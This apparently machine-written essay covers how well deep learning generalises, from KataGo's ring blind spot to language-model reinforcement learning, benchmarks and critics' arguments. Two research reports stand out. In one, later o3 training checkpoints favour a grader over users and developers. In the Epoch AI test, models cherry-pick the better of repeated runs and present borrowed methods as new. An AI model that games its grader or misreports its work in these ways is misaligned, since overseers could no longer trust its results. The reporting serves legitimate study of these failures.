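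Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) examined how Leela Zero judges ladders, the zigzag chases in Go, and identified a very small part of the network that causes the program's judgement of them. Leela Zero therefore seems to have dedicated machinery for a tactic that can occur all over the board. That machinery may still be wrong in some positions, and the program misjudges large rings of stones.

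A misjudgement of this kind can ruin a plan even if the program looks ahead well, because a line of play that leaves an endangered ring undefended will seem safe to it. Du proposed looking for a mechanism that counts liberties and would explain why the ring attack works. That would go further than the existing work on KataGo's rings, in which Wang and colleagues observed the activations without changing them.

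## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents described so far began with random parameters and learned a single game, or the games that a single program could generate. Before applying reinforcement learning to a large language model, developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This stage, called pretraining, involves no reward. To predict the next line of a proof, a recipe or a computer program, the network has to learn something about each, and it stores all of this in the same parameters.

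Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model learns to imitate worked examples, still by predicting tokens. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests. It writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then an answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. Each token counts as an action, and the language model itself is the policy.

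A common version of this training samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that problem. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is

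1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of containing both a success and a failure when p is 0.5, but only about an 8% chance when p is 0.01. A network with random parameters would write gibberish and practically never solve a competition problem. Pretraining therefore gets a language model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, as the curriculum of weak opponents did for Wang and colleagues' Go adversary.

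### New mathematics

Language models trained by reinforcement learning now solve famous open problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

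In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Its system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Claude's counterexample shows that a transformation in a certain broad class, acting on an infinite-dimensional space, need not map any smaller part of the space into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

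These problems come from three quite different fields, so the ability behind them cannot be a single trick. Nor can it be recall, since nobody had written the answers down. Still, all three are proofs, and mathematics has a feature that most work lacks, which is that one success is enough. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

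pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent finds a proof in one of every 2,000 attempts on average, 10,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one, and a proof checker can identify it. OpenAI's agents worked together, so their attempts were not independent, and nobody outside the company knows the true odds. One success is enough in a search for a proof, and the failed attempts use only computing time. In Go, by contrast, an opponent can make every game depend on the positions that KataGo plays worst. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore overwhelming evidence of what these systems can do at their best, but much weaker evidence of how they behave on an ordinary task when they get only one attempt, or on tasks where nobody can check the answer.

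### Changing the rules after training

In the most cited controlled test, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues further trained copies of Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B by either imitation or reinforcement learning, then changed the rules of the task.

One task is a card game in which the model gets four cards and has to combine their values into an expression equal to 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the instructions included the new values. With a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2, the model could simply add the cards under the training rule, since 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 24. Under the test rule, adding the cards gives 27, so the model has to find another expression, such as 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4. The other task is to follow directions through city streets. The model turned by naming a compass direction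 in training, but had to say "left" or "right" in the test.

| Altered-rules test | Before further training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Imitation almost destroyed a skill the model already had, whereas reinforcement learning improved performance under rules it had never rewarded, which few of the Atari agents managed. The gains are modest, though, and 15% is a poor score in a game of arithmetic, so "generalizes" in the title is somewhat too strong for the results in the table. The model also had an advantage over the Atari agents because it could read about the rule change. Reinforcement learning needed some imitation first, so that the model would produce answers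 in a form the checker could parse, and it could not repair the damage when that first stage had gone on too long.

Chu and colleagues also changed how the tasks looked. After training on black suits only, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 41.2% of card problems with red suits, up from 23.6%, while the model trained by imitation fell to 13.7%. These tests all measure altered-task generalisation and do not show whether practice at cards makes a model better at anything else.

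### Does the training add ability or concentrate it?

Reinforcement learning might teach a language model new skills, or it might mostly make the model use, more reliably, skills it picked up in pretraining. Scores on a single attempt cannot separate these, but pass@k helps. As *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes, several studies have found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for larger k. A small example with invented numbers shows how both can happen:

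| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 20% | 20% | 83% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is more than twice as good as the original on the first try, but it solves fewer problems than the original when both get eight tries. *MS-TTRL* suggests that training may concentrate probability on a narrower set of successful lines of reasoning. A self-play program narrows in the same way when it stops visiting positions it has learned to avoid.

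Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined how training changes the tables of parameters (matrices) that make up a model. Any change to a matrix can be split into simple components, each defined by one column and one row of numbers. Keeping only the largest component recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, across eight models and seven training algorithms. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that component describes a change to almost 17 million parameters with just 8,192 numbers. A change this simple seems more likely to strengthen an existing ability than to build a new one. The evidence is not conclusive, because a simple change to a network that already contains a great deal can have complicated effects.

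If reinforcement learning builds on what a model learned in earlier stages, the variety of that earlier training should matter. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) tested this by choosing worked examples for the imitation stage that reached their answers in different ways. Two copies of the open model OLMo3-7B then received the same kind of reinforcement learning on a collection of problem environments. On environments that the worked examples had not covered, the copy trained on more varied examples had a pass@8 16.9 percentage points higher. In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote all the candidate examples, so the benefit could not come from selecting examples written by a better model. Varied selection still improved average pass@8 on ten mathematics benchmarks by 3.39 to 6.17 points.

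The formula for mixed groups suggests why. Suppose one model solves half its training problems every time and the other half never, while another solves each problem half the time. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but the first never produces a mixed group and the second almost always does. The study's explanation is similar: varied examples give the model more to learn from once reinforcement learning begins, without necessarily making it more accurate at the start. Since both copies went on to practise on the test environments, the 16.9 points measure how much better the model was prepared to learn, not how it would do on tasks it had never practised.

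### What varied training selects for

Experiments in CoinRun and XLand showed that agents learn to rely on whatever stays the same across their training. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues have tried to formalise this kind of observation mathematically for language models. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

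A simplified example shows why training on more varied environments should favour general strategies over narrow tricks. If all 10,000 training updates come from one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced by every update. If the updates are split evenly across 500 environments, each such trick can be reinforced by only 20, while a strategy that helps everywhere can still be reinforced by all 10,000.

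That is partly good news for generalisation, because checking one's work helps on almost any task. But so does working out what the grader will reward and supplying it, and the framework includes reward-seeking as a trait that varied training could favour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compare this worry to the CoinRun agent that ran right instead of seeking the coin. In July they reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it tried to satisfy. Versions from later in the run favoured the grader more.

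The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026), a course project that attempted a replication, did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One course project on a different model can't overturn the original result, but it leaves open whether the effect depends on model size or on the length or variety of training.

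### A puzzle solver that fails on solved puzzles

Two experiments with small transformers show how language models behave without broad pretraining. In both, the models learned purely by imitation, so the results are evidence about the architecture and its data, not about reinforcement learning.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models to apply two operations to four-letter strings. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on, so COLD becomes PBYQ. The other rotates the string, so PBYQ becomes QPBY. The models learned to carry out two operations in a row, writing down the intermediate step. They were always right on pairs of operations from training. On new pairings of the same operations they were right about 0.01% of the time, though a very small amount of training on those pairings fixed this. They also failed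 on strings with one letter more or fewer. The researchers conclude that written-out reasoning is a brittle product of the training distribution. This is well supported for models this small, trained on nothing else, but it does not follow for a model that has read about ciphers, alphabets and many other subjects.

The other experiment uses the 15 puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame with one empty square until they are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (23 September 2026), Bhatia invents a 17-symbol language for the puzzle: fifteen tiles, the empty square and a full stop. A sentence lists the starting board in 16 symbols, then names the tile that moves at each step, and ends with the full stop once the puzzle is solved. A simple program solved a million random boards, and a transformer learned to continue such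 sentences.

The trained model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards, and in 2,996 of them it made exactly the moves the program would have made. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it cannot have memorised its answers. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from completion. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It did the same on a board that was already solved, instead of writing the full stop. It assigned its first mistakes a probability of over 97%.

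Only about one in three million random boards is easy enough to solve in 20 moves or fewer, so there was about a 28% chance that the million training boards included even one. By the formula in the first section, q was close to zero, so performance on these easy boards had almost no effect on training.

Every solution in the training data, however, passes through a board that is one move from completion. The model had therefore handled that situation a million times, but always at the end of a long sequence that began with a scrambled board. It had never seen an almost finished board in the first 16 places. A person who knows the puzzle would treat the two situations as the same, but the model had learned how such sequences continue. This makes the failure more like the Nim program's than KataGo's, because a short rule (if the tiles are in order, stop) covers every case, and the model learned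 something else that worked on nearly all the boards it was given.

Bhatia calls this uneven pattern "jagged intelligence" because people find it hard to predict what a system can and cannot do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that such systems understand the world as people do, uses the phrase in an essay for *The Yale Review* about impressive abilities alongside elementary blunders. The pattern is jagged relative to what people find difficult, but the puzzle model's boundary is fairly smooth when measured by distance from the training data. The model does well on the kind of board it often saw and badly on other kinds. Hardly anyone outside the company behind a large commercial model knows what it was trained on, so few people can measure its boundary this way, and its failures are more surprising.

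### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games designed to be unfamiliar to both people and machines. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs it, gives players no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline, and people can solve every game. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs, so trying everything at random scores very low.

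Scores rose from almost zero to almost perfect within months. The harness in the table is the software that shows the model each screen, carries out its actions and controls how much of the history the model can still access.

| Model | Date | Games and harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | first half of 2026 | semi-private | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | first half of 2026 | semi-private | 0.43% |
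| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | public, original harness | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | public, reasoning kept | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | second half of 2026 | semi-private, standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | second half of 2026 | semi-private, reasoning kept | 99.9% |

The first two scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which also examines 160 recordings of play. In one common failure, the models correctly identified what an action did but then inferred the wrong rules for the game. The July scores come from MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) and are not directly comparable with the others because they cover the public games.

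Much of the apparent inability came from the original harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions as well. When the model could keep its reasoning and a condensed record of the past, its score almost tripled. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same change raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% at its best settings. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% when it could keep its working state, compared with 35.2% otherwise. A low score on an unfamiliar task can therefore reflect the test conditions as much as how well the skill generalises.

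Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. For each game, it wrote notes on objects, rules and planned moves in its own compact shorthand. Like the Adaptive Agent in XLand, it learned each game without changing its parameters, but its games did not come from an XLand generator.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model can master tasks it has not practised, though it leaves some room for doubt. Any developer can train on the public games, and ARC Prize does not discuss whether Astra had practised on similar ones. The semi-private games share the public games' format, so "new" may again mean new combinations of familiar parts. Astra's worst case is also largely untested, because the result is an average over a fixed set of games and nobody has yet trained an adversary to design games that Astra loses. ARC Prize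 does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Inventing a training method

Research has no fixed goal of this kind. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to improve how language models are trained. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper describing it. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

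On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and at similar running times it achieved 15%. It appeared to be a copy of earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated almost identical training runs and reported the better results. The best of ten runs of a useless method will score, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level, so this practice makes noise look like progress. The models' own records show that they had identified this problem. Their write-ups described the methods as new and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included descriptions of the human method, still did not match it. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well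 as having them.

In mathematics, a proof checker can check each attempt immediately and is almost impossible to fool. Machine learning experiments are slow and expensive, and their results are noisy, so a researcher has to judge which ones to believe. That judgement is hard to reward automatically, and models have probably had less practice at it as a result.

The comparison covers only one invention. It also sets a single attempt by each model against a human success that was good enough to publish, and does not measure how often human researchers fail at the same thing. Other evidence on AI research is more favourable. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, though this required applying known methods rather than inventing one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026)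 reports that in November the evaluator METR found AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. Models can evidently speed up research considerably before they can do all of it.

### A specialist robot policy and general models

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, October 2026) is a robotics benchmark that compares a policy trained on its tasks with general models that were not, which few other benchmarks allow. It has ten household tasks, set in simulated kitchens, for a one-armed robot on a moving base. In each task the robot lacks information it needs, so it may have to open cupboards to find an object, turn cubes over to see their marks, or weigh parcels to find the odd one out. The robot presses a button to signal that it has finished, and any mistake at that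 point fails the whole attempt.

The specialist was π0.5, a robot policy that maps camera images to movements. The team fine-tuned it on 5,000 successful demonstrations, 500 for each task, totalling 366 hours. The general models had no training on the tasks. They received camera images and chose where to move the arm or the base, up to 200 times per attempt. The team tested all the models on the same 50 new instances of each task, in kitchens whose style did not appear in the demonstrations.

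| Task | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Fine-tuned π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle Box (undo sliding bolts in the right order) | 90% | 96% | 2% |
| Painted Cubes (check every face, then sort) | 36% | 30% | 0% |
| Locked Storage (find what unlocks each compartment) | 28% | 28% | 0% |
| Search Room (find a set of objects) | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Blackout Search (the same in the dark, with a lamp) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
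| All ten tasks | 23.8% | 23.2% | 0.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 each succeeded in 11 to 14% of attempts, and Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 2%. Two smaller open models never succeeded, mostly because they could not control the robot.

The specialist succeeded once in 500 attempts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar scenes, where small errors accumulate until the policy loops or stalls. But π0.5 also has no memory of what it has already searched, so it might do badly in the training kitchens too. It also learned by imitation, the training method that transferred worst in Chu and colleagues' experiments. The comparison therefore does not isolate narrow training as the cause, but it does show that broad knowledge can help more than hundreds of demonstrations of the task itself. Results on Atari and Go gave no reason to expect this.

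Liu and colleagues also tested the general models' physical skills separately, which helps explain their failures. GPT-6 Astra always managed to drive to an object and pick it up, and always opened an unfamiliar container when told how. Across the three models whose failures the team analysed, only 19 to 23% of failures came from clumsy execution. Another 38 to 41% came from missing evidence, typically because the robot never opened a hiding place that had been in view five or more times. GPT-6 Astra almost always pressed the button at the end, and was right 27% of the time.

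With the bolts of the Puzzle Box in plain view, Opus 5.5 and Astra both succeeded in 94.4% of attempts. When a cover hid how the bolts block each other, so that the robot had to learn the order by trying them, Astra succeeded in 96.4% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in only 36.8%. In 12 of its 26 failures, Opus 5.5 pulled the same blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan. Astra's skill at learning hidden rules by experiment appears in both ARC-AGI-3's flat puzzles and this simulated kitchen, and may have carried over from one to the other. Yet Astra did not find a complete set of objects in any of its 50 attempts at Search Room, which mainly requires the robot to keep opening cupboards.

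## The argument that these systems understand only particular situations, and the objections

On 17 February 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that an amateur had beaten KataGo, a top Go program. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a member of the team behind the attack, told the newspaper that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Some critics of deep learning go further and argue that such systems understand only situations like those in their training, however well they perform there. KataGo made a good example because nobody doubted its strength, yet it misjudged positions that a beginner could judge.

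### What Russell and Marcus concluded from the Go result

Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee that July. He compared the Go attack with adversarial images, in which invisible changes to a few pixels make a program misclassify a picture. He said such images are in some sense unnatural, whereas the Go attack uses legal moves that would give a human opponent no trouble. He concluded that the superhuman performance of deep learning systems "may sometimes be illusory", because they may fail in situations unlike their training data.

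Russell made this cautious claim in the same testimony in which he warned that machines may come to exceed human abilities in every relevant respect. He also described the field's usual definition of intelligence, by which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. By that definition, KataGo is very intelligent at Go as long as nobody steers the game towards a ring. Its results against ordinary opponents are weak evidence of how it will perform against an opponent who steers the game that way.

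Russell overstated when he said that an average player can beat these programs. Pelrine was about a 6-dan amateur, roughly the equivalent of an international master in chess. But a near-beginner can save the ring, which is enough to support the argument.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, took Pelrine's win as support for a doubt he had held since AlphaGo's victory in 2016. He had wondered whether AlphaGo deeply understood Go or relied on massive amounts of data, and how it would cope with strange styles of play. He wrote that nobody can be sure such systems will extend what they know to new circumstances. He linked the loss to the errors of driverless cars and chatbots, and pointed out that "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers in a network, not depth of understanding. Melanie Mitchell, who wrote about jagged intelligence in *The Yale Review*,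 has similar doubts.

### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, had already argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. His measure accounts for the system's starting knowledge, the experience it receives and how far the new tasks differ from that experience.

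KataGo's network trained on roughly 57 million games, about 780 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for twenty years. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, skill gained through so much practice counts for little. The comparison is rough because a person also brings knowledge from outside Go, which the definition also takes into account.

Chollet's case therefore does not depend on the ring attack. Even if KataGo had no blind spots, its skill would still be weak evidence of intelligence in his sense. For him, the number of ring positions KataGo needs to train on before it can handle new ones is more informative than the fact that it lost.

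### The argument in steps

None of these critics sets out the whole argument formally, but it can take this form:

1. A player who has grasped a concept applies it correctly to unfamiliar shapes.
2. KataGo misjudges large rings, although their safety depends on liberties and eyes, like that of any other group.
3. Much weaker human players judge the same rings correctly, so the positions are not too difficult.
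4. KataGo has therefore learned something that matches the concept in positions like those it trained on, but not everywhere.
5. Other deep learning systems learn in a similar way, so they too understand only situations like those they trained on.

The evidence for steps 2 and 3 is very good. Step 1 is too strong as stated, because people who understand a concept still make mistakes with it. The first objection below relies on this point.

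The claim that these systems understand only situations like those they trained on has to be about kinds of position, because KataGo usually plays superbly in positions it has never encountered. At around 200 moves a game, its training covered some 11 billion of the 10^170 or so positions that Go allows, so almost every position after the opening of a new game is new to it. Critics therefore need a way to tell whether a new position is of a familiar kind before they see how the system plays it. Otherwise they could decide what counts as familiar by whether the system succeeded, and no evidence could count against their claim.

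Step 5 extends the argument from one failure to all of deep learning. The extension to other Go programs is well supported, because Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and others also misjudge rings. Beyond Go, Russell cites similar weaknesses in programs that recognise images, speech and handwriting. But these examples can't establish how often systems fail in unfamiliar situations, because nobody keeps a record of the ones they handle well. The experiments on CoinRun and Atari are better evidence, since the researchers altered the games first and then counted both successes and failures.

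*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a more principled reason for step 5. It starts from what philosophers call systematicity. Anyone who can understand "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog", because both thoughts use the same parts. The paper argues that a neural network can learn to behave systematically, but nothing in its design makes it do so. It treats the many techniques for improving generalisation as patches that leave the design unchanged.

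This argument may be right about guarantees, which matter when an opponent is looking for the worst case, but it is a poor guide to what networks will learn. The paper, published in March 2026, presents the persistent difficulty of ARC tasks for large neural models as what its analysis predicts. Within months, GPT-6 Astra had an almost perfect score on the newest version of the test.

### A concept that is nearly right

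One reply to step 4 is that KataGo has the concept but gets one rare case wrong. Wu's two ways of counting liberties, as a set of points or as a running sum, agree in almost every game. It seems odd to say that a player who counts correctly 99.9% of the time does not understand counting.

People use rules of this kind too. In Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a common rule for telling a real eye from a false one. If the opponent controls two or more of an eye's four diagonal corners, the eye is usually false, because the opponent can cut off and capture some of the stones around it. The rule fails for a shape called the two-headed dragon, in which a group loops round and joins itself through two eyes that both look false. The loop keeps the stones connected, so the group lives. Wu says this shape fools people at first too.

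Professional Go players also had ideas that were nearly correct. In *go lives* (2026), a conversation between the game designer Frank Lantz and the Go teacher Nate Morse, Morse describes how AI changed the opening. Players used to rely heavily on joseki, standard sequences of moves for the corners. They learned from the programs that for any such sequence there are situations in which a player should break it off early and move elsewhere. Nobody concluded from this that earlier professionals had not understood Go.

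Wu nevertheless argues that a person can usually understand the two-headed dragon quickly once somebody explains it, whereas a network seems to need examples of every variation. This is the better reply to the objection because it concerns how readily the error can be corrected.

The LessWrong post where Wu explained his theory in a 2023 comment had already described two possibilities. KataGo might have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that some extra training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that a new attack would always be possible, however many the developers fixed. The post called the second possibility very worrying.

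Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows which evidence can separate the two:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if there are many errors / probability if there are one or two)

Any imperfect player has some weakness, so the existence of one attack is only weak evidence about a system's understanding. The failure of repeated repairs is much stronger evidence. Suppose that a determined attacker would find some way to win with a probability of 99% if the system has many errors and 95% if it has only one or two. Finding an attack then multiplies the odds that it has many errors by just 1.04. Now suppose that new ring attacks would keep succeeding through repeated repairs with a probability of 80% in the first case and 10% in the second. Seeing that happen multiplies the odds by 8. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them.

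Tseng and colleagues' experiments fit the more worrying possibility better, because new attacks kept succeeding after each repair. But in some areas the errors seem to be limited. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong.

He blames the remaining errors on the number of possible combinations. The winner of a race to capture depends on each side's liberties, which liberties the two groups share, the size of any eyes and whether other groups are involved. Eight such features with four possible values each would give 4^8, or 65,536, kinds of race. A person handles them with a few principles and careful reading. The network apparently learns many of them separately, which is close to the claim in step 4.

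Wu has become less hopeful about a general solution. In early 2023, two months after KataGo began training on rings, he reported a dramatic improvement with no sign of levelling off. In the later interview, he said the problem was still unsolved as a matter of fundamental research.

### The dispute over natural concepts

The same LessWrong thread contains an argument about the natural abstraction hypothesis, a broader theory that some concepts describe the world so well that very different learners will arrive at them independently. For instance, a child and a neural network should both learn the concept of a tree, rather than a slightly different concept that includes a few lampposts. If the hypothesis is true, people have a better chance of understanding what goes on inside AI systems, because both will use similar concepts.

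Go looked like an easy test of the hypothesis that learners are drawn to natural concepts and not to near-copies of them. The game has few basic concepts, and the post's writer had been certain that programs like AlphaGo had learned them robustly. One commenter argued that KataGo was strong evidence against the hypothesis, because it seemed to have learned a near-copy of the concept of liberties, one that matched the real concept almost everywhere in normal play but differed just enough for a weak player to exploit.

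Wu answered that the set of empty points and the running sum are both simple concepts. Ordinary games contain so little data to tell them apart that a network may learn whichever is slightly easier for it. On this view, KataGo did learn a natural concept, but one that is natural for a network that passes messages between neighbouring points.

Other commenters thought the flaw was compatible with the hypothesis. One said that KataGo had almost learned the right concept and that training for robustness would bring it closer. Another saw evidence for natural concepts in the attack itself, because people can describe the adversary's method in ordinary Go terms and use it themselves. The adversary might instead have won through a series of slightly odd moves that no person could make sense of.

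Several independently trained networks made the same mistake, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer later turned out to share it. So these learners did converge, as the hypothesis predicts, but on something other than the human concept. That is a problem for the theory's practical promise, which depends on machines and people converging on the same concepts. The programs had similar training, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between very different learners would be.

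One prediction from the thread partly came true. A commenter imagined a network that could not recognise rings in general and learned to guard against them only in the top left corner. The attacker would move to the top right, the network would learn to guard against rings there and forget the top left, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, the attackers kept finding new kinds of ring, but the victims could still defend against the earlier adversaries, so they were accumulating partial solutions.

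### An unequal contest

Another objection is that no human has faced such an attack. KataGo's network was frozen, and the adversary could query it millions of times. A LessWrong commenter imagined someone querying a perfect simulator of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, millions of times, training a program to find a flaw, and then using that flaw to beat Carlsen himself. The commenter doubted that this person would really have beaten him.

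The post's writer replied that players already prepare with computers, and that the source of their knowledge does not affect the score. A person also cannot memorise millions of winning lines, so the computer has to supply something short and general that the player can apply in many positions. In chess, people call that an insight or a strategy. Pelrine learned such a strategy from the adversary and won with it unaided.

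The same writer expected that only another elite grandmaster could exploit any flaw in Carlsen's play. This is a plausible guess, but nobody can test it by keeping a person's play fixed and training against it for months. People do fall into simple traps outside their experience. In Dubey and colleagues' game, all 30 players walked straight to the princess and lost. Nobody has found a weakness as crude as KataGo's in a human expert by this method, but the evidence does not rule one out.

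People can at least adjust their play after a loss, which a fixed network cannot do between games. In the July 2026 match, Shin Jin-seo lost the first game to KataGo, then steered the second into a long and notoriously complicated corner sequence. According to Morse's account in Lantz, Shin had memorised KataGo's own answers to the sequence, and KataGo's calculations did not allow for an opponent who already knew them.

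Shin's win is a slightly awkward example for critics of deep learning, because he relied partly on memorising a particular situation, which is what they say machines do. But he also chose when to use what he had memorised, and that required knowledge about his opponent from outside the game.

KataGo can also fail without an adversary. Problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection of Go problems from the early 1700s, is a famous whole-board problem. One side has a string of more than a dozen stones with a single liberty left, yet the opponent cannot profitably capture it until the right moment. Wu told Go Magic that a program trained only for normal play is "basically hopeless" on this problem.

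Wu then trained a network on games that all started from this position. In about half a week it began to produce interesting moves that he had not seen in earlier human analysis, and enthusiasts continued the work for months. The initial failure supports step 4, since skill at ordinary Go did not carry over. The later success shows that this type of network can learn to play such a position well. But step 3 does not apply, because strong human players had also worked on the problem for centuries.

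### Superhuman on average

Wu describes Go programs as superhuman on average but not in the worst case. This suggests a different objection, that the ring attack shows something about the programs' worst-case performance but nothing about their understanding. Adam Gleave, who led the research on KataGo's defences, told Scientific American in 2024 that he had wrestled with whether "superhuman" was still the right word. His team had started to say "typically superhuman".

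Some of this dispute is about words. The LessWrong post originally described Go as "un-solved" in its title. Readers objected that a game is solved only when its result under perfect play is known, which was never true of Go. The writer then proposed a title saying that there were probably no superhuman Go programs yet. Morse said in 2026 that KataGo was "100% superhuman". Both descriptions are defensible, because KataGo is far stronger than any person in a normal game, but a prepared amateur can beat versions of it almost every time.

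Objectors are right that a rare blind spot barely lowers average skill, which is what matters to a player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. But average skill is poor evidence that the program understands Go, because a faulty rule for judging groups that works in 99.9% of games produces almost the same results as a correct one. Critics are right to look at unusual positions, because only those can show which rule a network has learned.

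The implications for AI in general are less clear. Gleave said that if researchers cannot fix the problem in a domain as simple as Go, they have little prospect of soon fixing jailbreaks, the prompts that get chatbots to produce harmful material. The comparison is fair in one respect, because jailbreaks also involve an opponent searching for ways to make the system fail. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, was more cautious. He thought the main lesson was that people do not fully understand the systems they build, though he told Scientific American that the results might superficially suggest that people will keep important cognitive advantages for some time.

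### Plans and concepts inside the networks

The experiments on Sokoban and chess networks seem to contradict the critics directly. Researchers found plans in the activations, and changing those plans changed the behaviour. Grandmasters also learned new ideas from AlphaZero. A system that only matched positions to stored answers would not contain such plans, so the crudest version of the critics' argument is wrong. Marcus's suspicion that AlphaGo might have had massive data "without true depth" looks too pessimistic about networks of this type.

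But step 4 is the claim that KataGo's concepts fail in unfamiliar positions, not that it lacks concepts, and a probe might not detect such failures. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read from KataGo's activations whether a large group is safe, then tests it on ordinary games. If dangerous rings arise in 0.1% of games, the probe will appear highly accurate whether the network has learned a correct rule or one that fails on rings. To tell which rule it has learned, the researcher would have to test the probe on rings, which requires already knowing about the weakness.

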